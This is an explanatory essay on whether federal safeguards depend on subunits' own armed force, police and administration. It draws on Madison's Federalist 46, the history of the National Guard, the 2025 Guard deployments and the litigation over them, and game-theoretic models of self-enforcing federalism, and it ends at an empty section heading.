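# Whether federal safeguards depend on subunits' own force, police and administration

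## What federations are and what power their parts can hold

A federation is a country with a national government and regional governments, where each level holds some authority that the other cannot take away on its own. The United States, Germany, Switzerland, India, Canada and Brazil are federations. Their regions are called states, Länder, cantons or provinces, and a general term for them is "subunit". The national government is the "centre".

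The centre usually commands the army and collects a large share of the taxes, so it could try to take over powers that belong to the subunits. Anything that keeps it from doing so is a federal safeguard. One account of this safeguard begins with Madison's *Federalist No. 46*, a 1788 newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution. On this account, subunits keep their legal authority only while they also hold real power, in the form of armed force, police, officials and records.

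### Federations, unitary states and confederations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* defines a federation by a division of powers between two levels of government that neither can alter alone, usually because a constitution fixes it. This distinguishes federations from the many other countries that have regional and local governments. Both levels also govern citizens directly, and citizens elect both. A California resident, for example, must follow state and federal laws, pays income tax to both governments and can be tried in state or federal court.

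In a unitary state, the central legislature may give powers to regions or towns, but it can typically take them back at any time. Da Silva (2023), in *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, distinguishes federations from unitary states by who can decide what, and when. In France or Israel, one central body has the final say on every subject, whereas in Canada or Germany at least two bodies each have the final say on something.

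A confederation has a weak centre that depends on its members. The members can typically leave, and they can veto many decisions. The centre often has no taxes or elections of its own, and its decisions bind the member governments but do not bind citizens directly. The North American states before the Constitution of 1787 and Switzerland until 1847 fit this description. Many scholars would also call the European Union a confederation, although it has several features of a federation.

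*Agonistic Federalism* (Huq and Clopton 2026), a study of hostile relations between Washington and the states, uses a looser definition. It requires only a layer of institutions between the centre and the localities, with its own leaders and representative bodies and a share in decisions. A region could meet this definition even if the centre could lawfully withdraw its powers at will. The stricter definition is more useful for studying safeguards, because nobody has promised to protect such powers.

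How a federation formed also affects what its subunits hold. Some federations, such as the United States, Switzerland and Australia, formed when independent states joined together. Others, such as India, Belgium and Spain, formed when a unitary state gave powers to its regions to keep the country together. States that join a union tend to bring their own treasuries, courts and armed men, while regions created by a unitary state start with whatever it chose to give them.

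Even a constitution that neither side may lawfully change can stop constraining them in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, federations tend to drift towards either secession or a unitary state, and federal courts often push them towards a unitary state by how they interpret the division of powers.

### Force, administration and information

A subunit's legal authority is its right to decide certain matters. Its practical power is separate and comes in different forms, each of which the subunit can hold or lose independently of the others.

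Coercive capacity means armed or police forces that the subunit itself commands and pays. For example, the officer who pulls over a speeding driver on an Ohio highway usually works for the state of Ohio or one of its local governments, and the President cannot dismiss that officer. Funding matters as well as command, because a police force that depends on central grants may hesitate to defy the centre even if the subunit gives its orders. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026) lists fiscal dependence on the centre, captured courts and central control of regional elections among the conditions in which subunits are unlikely to offer meaningful resistance. In those conditions, subunits may end up carrying out the centre's authoritarian policies.

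Administrative capacity means the officials, courts, jails and offices a subunit uses to carry out law. When a low-income family in the United States applies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, the clerk who checks the application generally works for the state or a county, although Congress wrote the basic rules and the federal government pays much of the cost.

Scholars disagree about who gains from arrangements of this kind. *States in the Separation of Powers* (Young 2025) compares two views. Edward Corwin, writing in 1950, saw such partnerships as steadily concentrating power in Washington, while Heather Gerken, sixty years later, saw them as a source of leverage for the states, which she called "the power of the servant".

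Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009), in *Uncooperative Federalism*, explain that states gain leverage because a government that delegates a task has to leave some discretion to whoever performs it. The central government can threaten to take the task back, but it often lacks the staff to do so, and the state may defy the threat. The threat weakens further once a programme is running, because state officials gain expertise that the centre lacks. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken caution that the state has discretion only where the centre's programme leaves gaps, and only while the centre chooses to let the state run it.

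Information about the population should be counted separately from administration because it is so easy to copy. A state's motor-vehicle office has the address, birth date and photograph of nearly every adult who drives there, and the federal government, which issues no ordinary driving licences, has to get those records from somebody else. A governor can tell police officers to stay out of a federal operation, and can give the same order again next year. But once the federal government has its own copy of a register, the subunit has little left to withhold until the copy goes out of date, even if its administrative staff is unchanged.

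### Deciding and carrying out

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example is a Red Queen who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed at once if the victim is at hand. She has complete despotic power but little infrastructural power, since anyone out of her sight is fairly safe.

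Modern democracies reverse the Queen's position. Their leaders cannot execute an opponent on a whim, but their governments can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. They can also call up stored information about almost anyone and enforce a decision nearly anywhere within the day. Mann crossed the two dimensions to get four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
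|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Rome, Assyria) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union come close) |

These are ideal types, and Mann described his generalisations about industrial societies as tentative. They are also difficult to apply to federations because he wrote of "the state" as a single organisation. He remarked that from Alaska to Florida nobody can hide from the modern state's reach, but most of the patrol cars, courtrooms and benefit offices that provide this reach in Alaska and Florida belong to the state governments or to cities and counties. A federation as a whole can therefore have great infrastructural power while its central government has much less.

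In that respect, the centre of a federation looks a little like Mann's feudal ruler, who governed through infrastructure that nobles, clergy and towns supplied and controlled. The likeness is partial, because modern subunits answer to voters and often spend the centre's money. It still suggests measuring infrastructural capacity separately for each level of government, as the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt later did for the regional states of nineteenth-century Germany and Italy.

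Mann also pointed out that the techniques that extend a state's reach, such as literacy, coinage, better roads and the telegraph, spread through society at large, so they need not shift the balance of power between the state and everyone else. The same reasoning applies inside a federation, where a governor can use a telegraph line just as a president can. A new technique strengthens the centre against the subunits only if the centre gains more from it than they do, or if it lets the centre do for itself what it used to ask of them.

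### The rival safeguards

Safeguards other than force and administration may also help hold a federation together. In *The Robust Federation*, Bednar (2009) argues that several safeguards work in combination, each covering different transgressions and failing under different circumstances. Four safeguards are usually listed.

- **Courts.** Judges can strike down central laws that trespass on subunit powers, acting as the independent umpire that John Stuart Mill recommended in 1861.
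- **Parties and elections.** Voters can punish a centre that overreaches, and national parties that depend on regional politicians have reason to listen to them.
- **Seats in the central legislature.** Where subunits have their own representation at the centre, as in the US Senate, they can block encroachments before these become law.
- **Public loyalty.** Citizens who feel attached to their region as well as to the country will resent an attack on either.

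Each of the four safeguards has known weaknesses. Many scholars think federal courts tend to favour centralisation. Elections may reward central politicians for encroaching on the subunits as well as for leaving them alone, as Bednar points out. Huq and Clopton, who are harsher about the American record, argue that the Senate and similar devices protected interests that happened to be concentrated in one place rather than state governments, and that parties stopped carrying state interests to Washington once they became thoroughly national. If they are right, two of the four safeguards offer little protection in the United States, and the power the states themselves hold matters more there. This would not mean that the same safeguards have failed in Germany or Switzerland.

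### Two versions of the claim

The strong version is that divided authority lasts only if subunits could resist the centre by force, while the broad version is that it lasts only if the centre needs the subunits' police, officials or information to govern.

The two are independent. A subunit might command a militia that the centre doesn't need, or run every welfare office in its territory without having any weapons. Madison's essay contains early versions of both, since he mentions refusal to cooperate with the Union's officers as well as the state militias.

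"Only if" makes each version a claim about a necessary condition. A federation whose subunits have kept their powers for decades without any force capable of deterring the centre would therefore count against the strong version. It would be stronger evidence if the centre had wanted those powers and failed to get them, since a division of authority may survive only because nobody has attacked it. A federation that collapsed although its subunits had armies is no evidence against the strong version, because the claim is that armies are necessary, not that they are enough.

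South Africa is a relevant case because its provinces have only a very limited supervisory role over a national police service, as Leuprecht, Hataley and Kölling report in the *Introduction* to their comparison of public security in nine federations. They also observe that democratic federations characteristically divide their security forces while authoritarian regimes centralise them. That pattern is consistent with the strong version but doesn't establish it. Governments that already respect limits may be the ones willing to share control of the police. The nine cases are also all democracies, so the comparison includes no federation that lost its democracy after the centre took control of the police.

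The strong version also depends on what "resist" means. No American state could defeat the US Army, so if resistance means winning, the condition already fails in the United States and the division of authority there should not have lasted. If resistance means making a takeover slow and difficult, a police force or even officials who refuse to cooperate might be enough, and the strong version begins to resemble the broad one. Force is also a clumsy deterrent. In *The Safeguards of Federalism* (2008), Bednar argues that retaliation between governments does too much damage to be used against minor encroachments and escalates easily. An armed subunit might therefore prevent an outright seizure of its powers but still lose them gradually.

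A federation would be strong evidence against the broad version if its centre had its own police, tax offices and population registers in every district, and so could govern without the subunits, but the subunits still kept their powers. Such a case is harder to recognise than a missing militia. A centre can replace almost any local official if it is willing to pay for a substitute, so how much it needs the subunits depends on what replacing them would cost.

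Dependence also occurs outside federations. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, citing the legal scholar Richard Schragger, note that French mayors have long had considerable influence in Paris, partly because the central government relied on them to get things done. Their influence shows that being needed can give local officials a voice even when the centre can revoke all their authority, but it does not refute the broad version.

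Subunits can also depend on the federal government. In 2025, after Maine allowed two transgender children to compete in a sporting event, the US Department of Agriculture cut off money for programmes that feed low-income children in the state. Huq and Clopton offer this as an example of cooperation used as a weapon. Each government depended on the other, because Maine ran the programmes with federal money. A test of the broad version therefore has to establish which side would lose less by ending cooperation, and then whether the subunit kept its authority after one side did so.

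## Madison's argument that state militias would deter federal tyranny

The *New York Packet* printed Madison's *Federalist 46* on 29 January 1788, while the states were still deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. Madison was answering critics who predicted that the new national government would absorb the states. His argument has several steps, and he discusses the militia only near the end.

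### Madison's premises

Madison began by arguing that Americans would feel closer to their state governments than to the federal one, because the states would hand out more jobs, look after more of people's everyday business and employ more of their friends and relatives. The war against Britain seemed to support this, since enthusiasm for Congress had faded quickly even while Congress was directing the fight. He expected members of Congress to favour their own states over the Union, much as state legislators favoured their own counties. He allowed that loyalties might shift if the federal government proved plainly better at governing.

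Madison then supposed that Congress overreached anyway. A state could obstruct an unpopular federal measure without weapons. Its citizens could refuse to work with federal officers, its governor could show disapproval, and its legislature could create legal obstacles. This would seriously impede the federal government in one large state, and Madison doubted that it would want to face several neighbouring states doing the same together. He argued that an attack on the authority of all the states would unite them, as fear of Britain had. Game theorists have since asked whether state governments would act together in that situation.

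Madison turned to armies only after this. He found a military takeover absurd, because voters would have to keep electing traitors for years while the states watched the army grow and kept supplying it. He granted the possibility for the sake of argument and replied that the state militias would win.

Madison argued that state militias would be enough to defeat a federal army. He thought loyalty, elections and refusals to cooperate would usually settle a dispute before any fighting began, and he did not make the stronger claim that the states needed militias to keep their authority.

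Madison concluded that the federal government would either depend on the people, who would restrain it, or lack their confidence, in which case the states would defeat it with the people's help. This argument leaves out a federal government that much of the country supports and a few states oppose. Such a government could override those states and still win elections. The Civil War, the school crisis at Little Rock in 1957 and the troop deployments of 2025 all look more like this than like thirteen states united against a Congress without popular support.

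### The arithmetic, then and now

Madison put the largest army any country can sustain at one-hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of the people able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. The states' militia of nearly half a million would outnumber them by about 17 to 1 to 20 to 1.

Madison's army figure implies a population of 2.5 to 3 million. The 1790 census counted 3.9 million, including about 700,000 enslaved people, so he may have left them out or guessed low. The full count would allow an army of 39,000 and lower the ratio of militiamen to soldiers to about 13 to 1, which would still have supported his argument.

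The argument relied on the militia's organisation as well as its numbers. The militiamen would serve under state governments they trusted and officers those governments appointed. Madison thought Europeans might be able to overthrow their kings with weapons alone, and was sure they would succeed if they also had local governments to organise them.

Rounded recent figures give a very different result:

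| | Centre's troops | Force on the states' side | States' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison's estimate, 1788 | 25,000–30,000 | 500,000 militia | 17–20 to 1 |
| Today, if the states keep the National Guard | 1.3 million on active duty | 430,000 Guard and 750,000 state and local police | 0.9 to 1 |
| Today, if the President takes command of the Guard | 1.7 million | 750,000 state and local police | 0.4 to 1 |

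Active-duty forces make up about 0.4 per cent of a US population of roughly 340 million, less than half the largest share Madison thought possible for a standing army. His militia was about one-sixth of the population he assumed, and the same share today would be some 57 million people. There are enough American gun owners to reach that number, but no state appoints their officers or drills them, and they would not all take the same side.

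The headcount comparison also leaves out weapons. In 1788 both sides would have carried muskets, whereas police officers now carry pistols and rifles and the armed forces have aircraft, armour and satellites. The states also could not easily mass their police, who work for about 18,000 separate agencies, most of which answer to a mayor or sheriff, not the governor. Other omitted factors favour the states. Many soldiers serve abroad or in non-combat jobs, occupying a hostile city takes many more people than defeating its police, and soldiers might refuse to fire on Americans.

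### Officials and organisation

In *Federalist No. 45*, published a few days earlier, Madison made a similar comparison of civilians. He argued that the states' legislators, judges, justices of the peace, militia officers and county and town officials would far outnumber federal employees, and would have more influence because they would live among the people they governed. His premise about civilian numbers has held up much better than the one about soldiers. State and local governments employ roughly 20 million people, about half of them in education, while the federal government employs fewer than 3 million civilians. Madison also expected state officers to collect most federal internal taxes, but the federal government built its own tax service. A large state workforce therefore does not by itself mean that the federal government depends on it.

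Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author, argued in *Federalist No. 28* that state governments could organise resistance to federal usurpation. In a unitary country, people who rise against a usurper have no government of their own to lead them, so they fight without a plan or supplies. State legislatures could notice a threat early, warn one another and raise forces. Hamilton also expected the federal government to check the states, and the people could support whichever was defending their rights.

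Hamilton defended federal regulation of the militia in *Federalist No. 29*. He argued that drilling every citizen to a professional standard would deprive the country of too much labour, so he proposed a smaller, well-trained corps. The states would appoint its officers, which he said would always give them the greater influence over it. He mocked opponents who imagined Congress marching Virginia's militia to subdue Massachusetts and Massachusetts's militia to subdue Virginia.

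### The Anti-Federalist objection

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed ratification, pointed to the Constitution itself. Article I lets Congress call up the militia to execute federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. Congress may also organise, arm and discipline the militia, and govern any part of it in federal service. The states appoint the officers and train the militia, but they must train it as Congress prescribes.

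Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate who had walked out of the Constitutional Convention, argued that giving Congress power over the militia took away the only protection a state would have against federal encroachment. George Mason warned Virginia's ratifying convention that Congress could ruin the militia by failing to arm it and then cite its weakness as a reason for a standing army. Madison replied that the states could still arm their own men.

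His reply answers Mason's worry about neglect but not Martin's about command. If the federal government can lawfully call up the half million militiamen whom Madison counted on the states' side, they may belong on the federal side instead. His argument would then rest on the hope that officers appointed by a state would side with it when the two governments gave conflicting orders.

### From state militia to federal reserve

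Congress passed two Militia Acts in 1792. One required free, able-bodied white men between 18 and 44 to enrol and provide their own muskets. It set no federal penalty for failing to do so, and many men never complied. The other let the President call up the militia, though in most cases of resistance to federal law, a federal judge first had to certify that the courts and marshals could not suppress it.

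Governors could still obstruct a call in practice. During the War of 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to hand over their militias, denying that there was an invasion or insurrection. A New York militiaman also ignored a call in that war, and in his case, *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the President alone decides whether such an emergency exists.

The compulsory militia decayed during the nineteenth century, and volunteer companies took its place. The Dick Act of 1903 turned these into the modern National Guard. It gave the states federal money and weapons and required their units to meet Army standards in return. At first the law limited federal service to nine months and to duty inside the country, but Congress dropped both limits in 1908.

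Under the National Defense Act of 1916, the federal government began paying Guard members for regular drills, setting qualifications for their officers and requiring members to swear an oath to the United States as well as to their state. Since 1933, everyone who has joined a state's Guard has also enlisted in a federal reserve force.

In the 1980s several governors refused to let their National Guard units train in Central America, and Congress responded by barring governors from withholding consent over a mission's location or purpose. Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, reasoning that Guard members leave the state militia while they are on federal duty. Congress also allows states to keep separate defence forces outside the Guard. About twenty states have one, but most are small and mainly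 useful after floods and storms.

The states can still use the Guard for ordinary purposes such as disaster relief, but they cannot count on commanding it in a serious conflict with the President. Martin was largely right about where the law would end up, although it took more than a century.

### State force used to deny rights

The Civil War was the closest thing to a test of Madison's argument. The seceding states had militias, officers they had chosen themselves and the loyalty of most of their white citizens. South Carolina's militia seized federal forts in Charleston harbour in December 1860, months before the main fighting began. Eleven states then fought for four years to preserve slavery, and lost. Most of the other states raised regiments for the Union instead of joining them. The armed states did not represent the nearly four million people they held in slavery, whom Madison's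 phrase "the people themselves" leaves out.

In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus ordered the Arkansas National Guard to surround Central High School in Little Rock, where the Guard turned away nine Black students whom a federal court had ordered the school to admit. Faubus withdrew the troops after a judge ordered him to stop interfering, and a mob gathered. President Eisenhower then took command of the whole Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men, and sent around 1,000 regular Army paratroopers. The Guardsmen obeyed, and some were soon escorting the students between classes.

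Little Rock counts against Hamilton's confidence in state officers. It also counts against the idea that local force inherently protects liberty, because a force strong enough to stop a tyrannical central government can also stop one that is enforcing people's rights.

### The Guard deployments of 2025

In June 2025 President Trump sent California's National Guard into Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. It was the first time since 1965 that a president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission, according to Fortune (2025). The Pentagon addressed its order to the adjutant general, the officer who runs California's Guard, and he handed over the troops despite Governor Gavin Newsom's objection. Trump called up 4,000 members in two batches. California sued, and on 12 June, four days after troops reached the city, a federal court issued an order against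 the call-up (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). A week later the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) suspended that order, and Trump kept control of the Guard.

Trump relied on section 12406 of Title 10 of the US Code, which descends from the militia statutes of 1903 and 1908, to federalize the National Guard in Los Angeles. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, lists the law's three grounds for federalization: an actual or threatened foreign invasion, an actual or threatened rebellion against federal authority, and a President "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

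In October, Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard for Chicago, and a day later he sent Texas Guard members there too. Texas's governor supported the move, but Illinois's government did not want the Texas troops. Hamilton had ridiculed a similar scenario, in which one state's militia was sent to another.

A federal judge blocked the Illinois deployment, and the Supreme Court left the block in place in *Trump v. Illinois* on 23 December 2025. The majority thought "regular forces" in section 12406 most likely meant the US military, not civilian officers such as immigration agents. On that reading, a President can use the section only if he is unable to execute the laws with the military, a condition that makes sense only where the military could lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids the military to do so unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, and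 Trump had cited no statute that did. He claimed an inherent power to use the military to protect federal staff and buildings, but his lawyers also said that such protection does not count as "executing the laws". The majority replied that, if so, it could hardly count as executing the laws under section 12406 either.

The 6–3 ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether judges may review a President's factual findings. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds and warned that presidents might now send regular troops more often. Justice Alito, in dissent, objected that the majority had accepted an argument Illinois gave up in the lower courts. He also thought a President could be "unable" to enforce the law, in the everyday sense of the word, if doing so would require unacceptable sacrifices elsewhere.

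Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* reports that Trump then announced he would withdraw the federalised Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and said he might return in a stronger form.

On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided the California appeal, upholding the original order against Trump by two votes to one, with a Trump appointee in the majority. The judges rejected the claim that Los Angeles had seen a "rebellion" as outside the "range of honest judgment", according to the California Governor's Office (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*. The governor's office was a party to the case, but Somin also notes that the court defined rebellion narrowly. Somin reads the decision as giving presidents only limited deference, whereas EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026)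 reports that the panel called its own review highly deferential. These accounts can both be right, since even a very deferential court may find that a President's claim falls short.

### Deference under the Insurrection Act

Neither ruling settled what happens if a President invokes the Insurrection Act, which lets troops enforce the law directly. The Act has four triggers:

- a state asks for help against an insurrection;
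- the President "considers" that obstruction or rebellion has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts;
- violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that the state fails to protect;
- violence or conspiracy obstructs federal law.

Only the first of the Insurrection Act's triggers requires the state's consent. The Trump administration holds that courts cannot review a President's decision to use the Act, and lawyers usually think courts owe that decision great deference. Braver (2026) argues in *Deference Due?* that courts owe deference only where the text refers to what the President "considers" to be the case. In 1792 Congress rejected wording that would have left the decision to the President's judgment. In 1861, during the dispute over Lincoln's use of force against the seceding states, it added such wording to the trigger about judicial proceedings.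 It did not repeat that wording when it created two more triggers in 1871. If Braver is right, *Martin v. Mott* carries less weight for the present Act than those who rely on the case assume.

Deference matters less if the triggers are narrow. *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai, 2026) argues from the drafting history that the law places substantial limits on the President. Others would have Congress rewrite it. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) proposes a single modern statute with enforceable limits and judicial review, and *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference* (Braver, 2026) would abolish the obstruction trigger. Cutting too deeply has a drawback, since Congress enacted the 1871 provisions in response to Ku Klux Klan terror that southern states would not or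 could not stop, and Eisenhower relied on the Act at Little Rock.

### Whether courts or state force protected the states

In 2025 the courts provided most of the states' protection against federalised troops. No governor ordered police or Guard members to resist the troops. California, Oregon and Illinois sued, and Trump announced the withdrawal after losing at the Supreme Court. The protection was slow and uneven. In Illinois the judge's order kept the troops from deploying, but Guard members remained in Los Angeles under federal command for months while the appeal continued.

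The states' own capacity still mattered. All three states argued that civilian police had coped with the scattered violence at the protests, and all three trial judges found that the President could enforce the law without soldiers. A state with no working police force would have had trouble making that argument. The Supreme Court, however, decided the Illinois dispute on the meaning of the statute, not on conditions in Chicago.

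The administration's brief contains a more direct sign of dependence. According to Just Security, government lawyers said that regular soldiers would be worse than the Guard at protecting federal staff, because Guard members know the area and have ties to the community. They added that sending regulars might make state and local police even less willing to help. Local knowledge and police cooperation were therefore useful to the federal government, as Madison had expected, but federal command of the Guard gave the President some of that knowledge without the governor's agreement.

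The episode is modest evidence against the strong version of the claim. Three states that could not have resisted the US military lost control of Guard units and then got them back. But Trump had not tried to abolish the states' wider powers, so the cases show little about how a state would fare against a more determined attack. The courts' own position also remains uncertain, because federal judges command no troops and the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Department of Justice. At Little Rock a President sent soldiers to enforce a court's order against a governor, whereas in 2025 the order was against the President himself and its effect depended on his decision to comply.

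## Whether a division of power can last when the parts have no force

An account of federal safeguards has to explain why a leader who commands an army would give way to a court, as Trump did over the Guard. One explanation is that constitutional limits last when they are self-enforcing, meaning that leaders expect to do worse by breaking them than by keeping them. This leaves open why leaders would expect to do worse, and whether the subunits need armed force to create that expectation.

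### The federal bargain

The political scientist William Riker described federations as bargains in *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964). In his account, one group of politicians wants a larger territory but cannot conquer it, or would rather not pay for a conquest. Another group gives up some independence because it fears a foreign enemy or hopes to share in the union's expansion. Riker thought that once the threat had passed, the centre kept to the bargain mainly because of the structure of political parties, in which national leaders may need regional politicians for nominations and votes. His explanation does not require the regions to have armies after the founding.

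De Figueiredo and Weingast (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, start from a design problem Riker had stressed. A centre needs enough power to provide common goods such as defence and to punish members that fail to contribute, but it can use the same power to take over everything else. In their model, a state contributes only if the expected fine for not contributing exceeds what it would save. If it saves 1 and the centre catches half the offenders, the fine must exceed 2.

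The states' threat to leave restrains the centre, but the threat weakens as states stand to lose more by leaving. For de Figueiredo and Weingast, the main deterrent is the force a state can expect to face if it secedes. A central power to call up the state militias improves the common defence, but it also makes secession harder, which lets the centre keep more of the union's benefits. Luther Martin made a similar complaint about the militia clauses in 1788.

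Such problems can arise without differences or dislike between regions. Bednar showed in an early paper that governments with identical, selfish preferences can make a federation unstable.

### A game with two subunits

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can violate some citizens' rights as long as the others do not help defend them. The same reasoning applies to subunits, as an example with invented numbers shows.

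A federation has two subunits, East and West. Each holds powers worth 8 points a year to it, and the centre's position is worth 2. The centre tries to take powers worth 3 from East. A subunit loses 1 point by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both subunits resist. If it succeeds, East keeps its powers and the centre drops to 0.

| East | West | East's points | West's points | Centre's points |
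|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits | Stays out | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Resists | Stays out | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Submits | Resists | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Resists | Resists | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The subunits can always win if they resist together. But if the game is played only once, West gets 8 by staying out and 7 by resisting, whatever East does. East can work this out, so it submits and keeps 5 instead of resisting alone and getting 4, and the centre takes the powers unopposed.

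West has more reason to help East if West may be the next target. Suppose West values a point next year at 0.9 of a point today, and discounts each later year in the same way. Losing 3 points every year, starting next year, would then be equivalent to losing 27 points now. Since West gives up 1 point by helping East, it should help if staying out would raise the chance of such a loss by more than 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent. If the centre expects West to reason like this, it leaves East alone, because a failed attempt would reduce its own score from 2 to 0. Neither subunit then has to give up points to resist.

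The centre can undermine this by sharing what it takes. If it takes 3 points from East every year and passes 1 to West, it still gains 2, and West gains by staying out for as long as the arrangement lasts. Helping East now makes sense for West only if it sees at least a 31 per cent chance that the centre will end the payments next year and take 3 points from West.

Baker (2001), in *Putting the Safeguards Back into the Political Safeguards of Federalism*, describes a legal counterpart to this. She distinguishes federal officials who expand their own power at the expense of all the states from a majority of states that use federal law to impose their preferences on the rest. Her example is an effort by interests in socially conservative parts of the country to set a national definition of marriage and so undermine other states' moves to legalise same-sex unions. States that want the federal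 policy have no reason to defend the states that object to it. Madison assumed that an attack on state authority would unite the states, which is plausible only if the centre attacks them all at once or cannot win any of them over with benefits.

### Force without agreement, and agreement without force

In the example so far, both subunits know the centre has broken the rules, but real encroachments are often open to dispute. Suppose that West would join the resistance whenever it believed the centre had violated the constitution, and that nobody can be sure whether it will believe this.

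If East puts the chance that West will agree below one in three, it does better to submit. Above that, East will resist, but the centre will still act if the chance is below 60 per cent, because success gives it 5 points and failure 0, compared with 2 for doing nothing. A clearer constitution that raised the chance of agreement from 50 to 70 per cent would therefore deter the centre, even though the subunits' combined strength stayed the same.

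De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that states that write a constitution together can agree in advance on what counts as an encroachment, so they know when to act together. A court can do something similar by ruling that a violation has occurred. In the United States, this kind of agreement did not extend to slavery. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on that issue.

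Subunits that agree on a violation also need some way to hurt the centre. Suppose both subunits recognise the violation and protest, but their protest takes only 1 point from the centre and does not reverse the seizure. The centre gained 3 points from the seizure, so it ends up with 4, twice what it had before. To deter it, the protest would have to take away more than 3 points. Madison made the general point in 1787 when he wrote that "a sanction is essential to the idea of law", a line that Bednar quotes.

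In the game, the harm to the centre could come from soldiers, but also from lost elections, unpaid taxes or officials who stop processing its paperwork. The strong version of the claim is that only force can do enough harm, whereas the broad version also counts the loss of the subunits' help.

The size of the encroachment matters too. If the centre takes half a point at a time, East would lose more by resisting than by giving way that year, so it may let each step pass. The combination of safeguards that Bednar favours helps because courts can deal with violations too small to justify a confrontation, and voters or parties can punish a centre that ignores the courts.

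### Officials the centre cannot dismiss

Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020) give a modern statement of the broad version in *Federalism for the Worst Case*. They consider what would happen if an authoritarian president, supported by Congress, tried to take control of the United States step by step. In other countries, such leaders have sought control of the courts, police, prosecutors and the bodies that run elections. In the United States, most of these belong to state and local governments, and the president cannot appoint or dismiss their staff.

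American state and local governments employ far more police and judges than the federal government does. In 2008 state and local police agencies employed about 1.1 million people, including civilians, while the federal government had about 120,000 full-time officers. State trial courts had more than 10,600 judges in 2010, while the entire federal judiciary had 860 authorised judgeships.

The power to dismiss officials matters more to the argument than the number of officials. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that the federal bureaucracy is too large for a would-be dictator to control. Landau and colleagues reply that federal civil servants owe much of their protection to statutes and executive orders, which a president and a friendly Congress can change. Turkey had a large civil service with a long tradition of independence, yet its government dismissed around 150,000 officials in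 the year after the failed coup of 2016. A US president has no comparable power over a state's officials, even in an emergency.

Venezuela shows what can happen without that protection. After a coup attempt in 2002, President Hugo Chávez moved to centralise the police. His government disbanded the Caracas metropolitan force, then the country's largest, which had answered to a mayor who opposed him. It also created a national police force, which later took part in violently repressing protests.

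Landau and colleagues expect state officials to slow a takeover, which might give the opposition time to regroup or win an election, but they do not claim that these officials could stop a determined president. They expect little help from states that the president's party governs, and rely on the other party probably always holding a substantial number of states. In the game's terms, they assume that West may stay out and hope that East can hold out until the next election.

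The article acknowledges that the same arrangements have done great harm. State control of elections and courts helped southern states maintain Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation and disenfranchisement that lasted into the 1960s. The article therefore does not claim that the arrangements are good on balance.

The Venezuelan evidence also suggests only that officials outside the centre's control may delay a takeover, not that a division of authority must collapse without them. The effect of taking over the police is hard to isolate, because Chávez was taking over the courts and other institutions as well.

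### Loyalty to the subunit

Citizens' attachment to their region may also protect a division of power. Levy (2007), in *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties*, points out that real provinces fit badly with the usual economic and democratic arguments for federalism, such as the argument that people can move to whichever province offers the taxes and services they prefer. Most federations have only a few provinces, which are large, hard to alter and often tied to an ethnic or cultural identity.

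Levy argues that these features make more sense if federalism is meant to counter centralisation. Provinces can then resist the central government because they are permanent, large enough to hold political power and able to command their citizens' loyalty. He finds this idea in an older liberal tradition that includes Montesquieu, the *Federalist* essays and Tocqueville.

In *Federalism as a Constitutional Principle*, Young considers courts and political rivalry important, but he similarly doubts that American federalism will survive and flourish unless people still feel some loyalty to their states. The legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin think that most of this loyalty has gone. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does Declining Popular Identification with State Governments Undermine the Case for Federalism?*, they contrast Americans with French-speaking Quebecers, many of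 whom identify with Quebec at least as much as with Canada.

Loyalty would help with only part of the problem in the game. East's citizens may be willing to bear more hardship for East, but devotion to West gives West's citizens no reason to help East. It could even make them readier to accept a bargain at East's expense. West's citizens will join the resistance only if they also care about the federation's rules or fear that they will be next.

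South Africa is a difficult case for the loyalty argument. Its nine provinces date from 1994, when they replaced four older provinces and ten "homelands" that the apartheid government had set up for Black South Africans. Most of the nine had not existed before as political units to which residents could be loyal, yet all still have their own legislatures and governments. Loyalty seems to explain more in Quebec, and perhaps in Austria, where regional identities are much older.

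### Austria, South Africa and Canada

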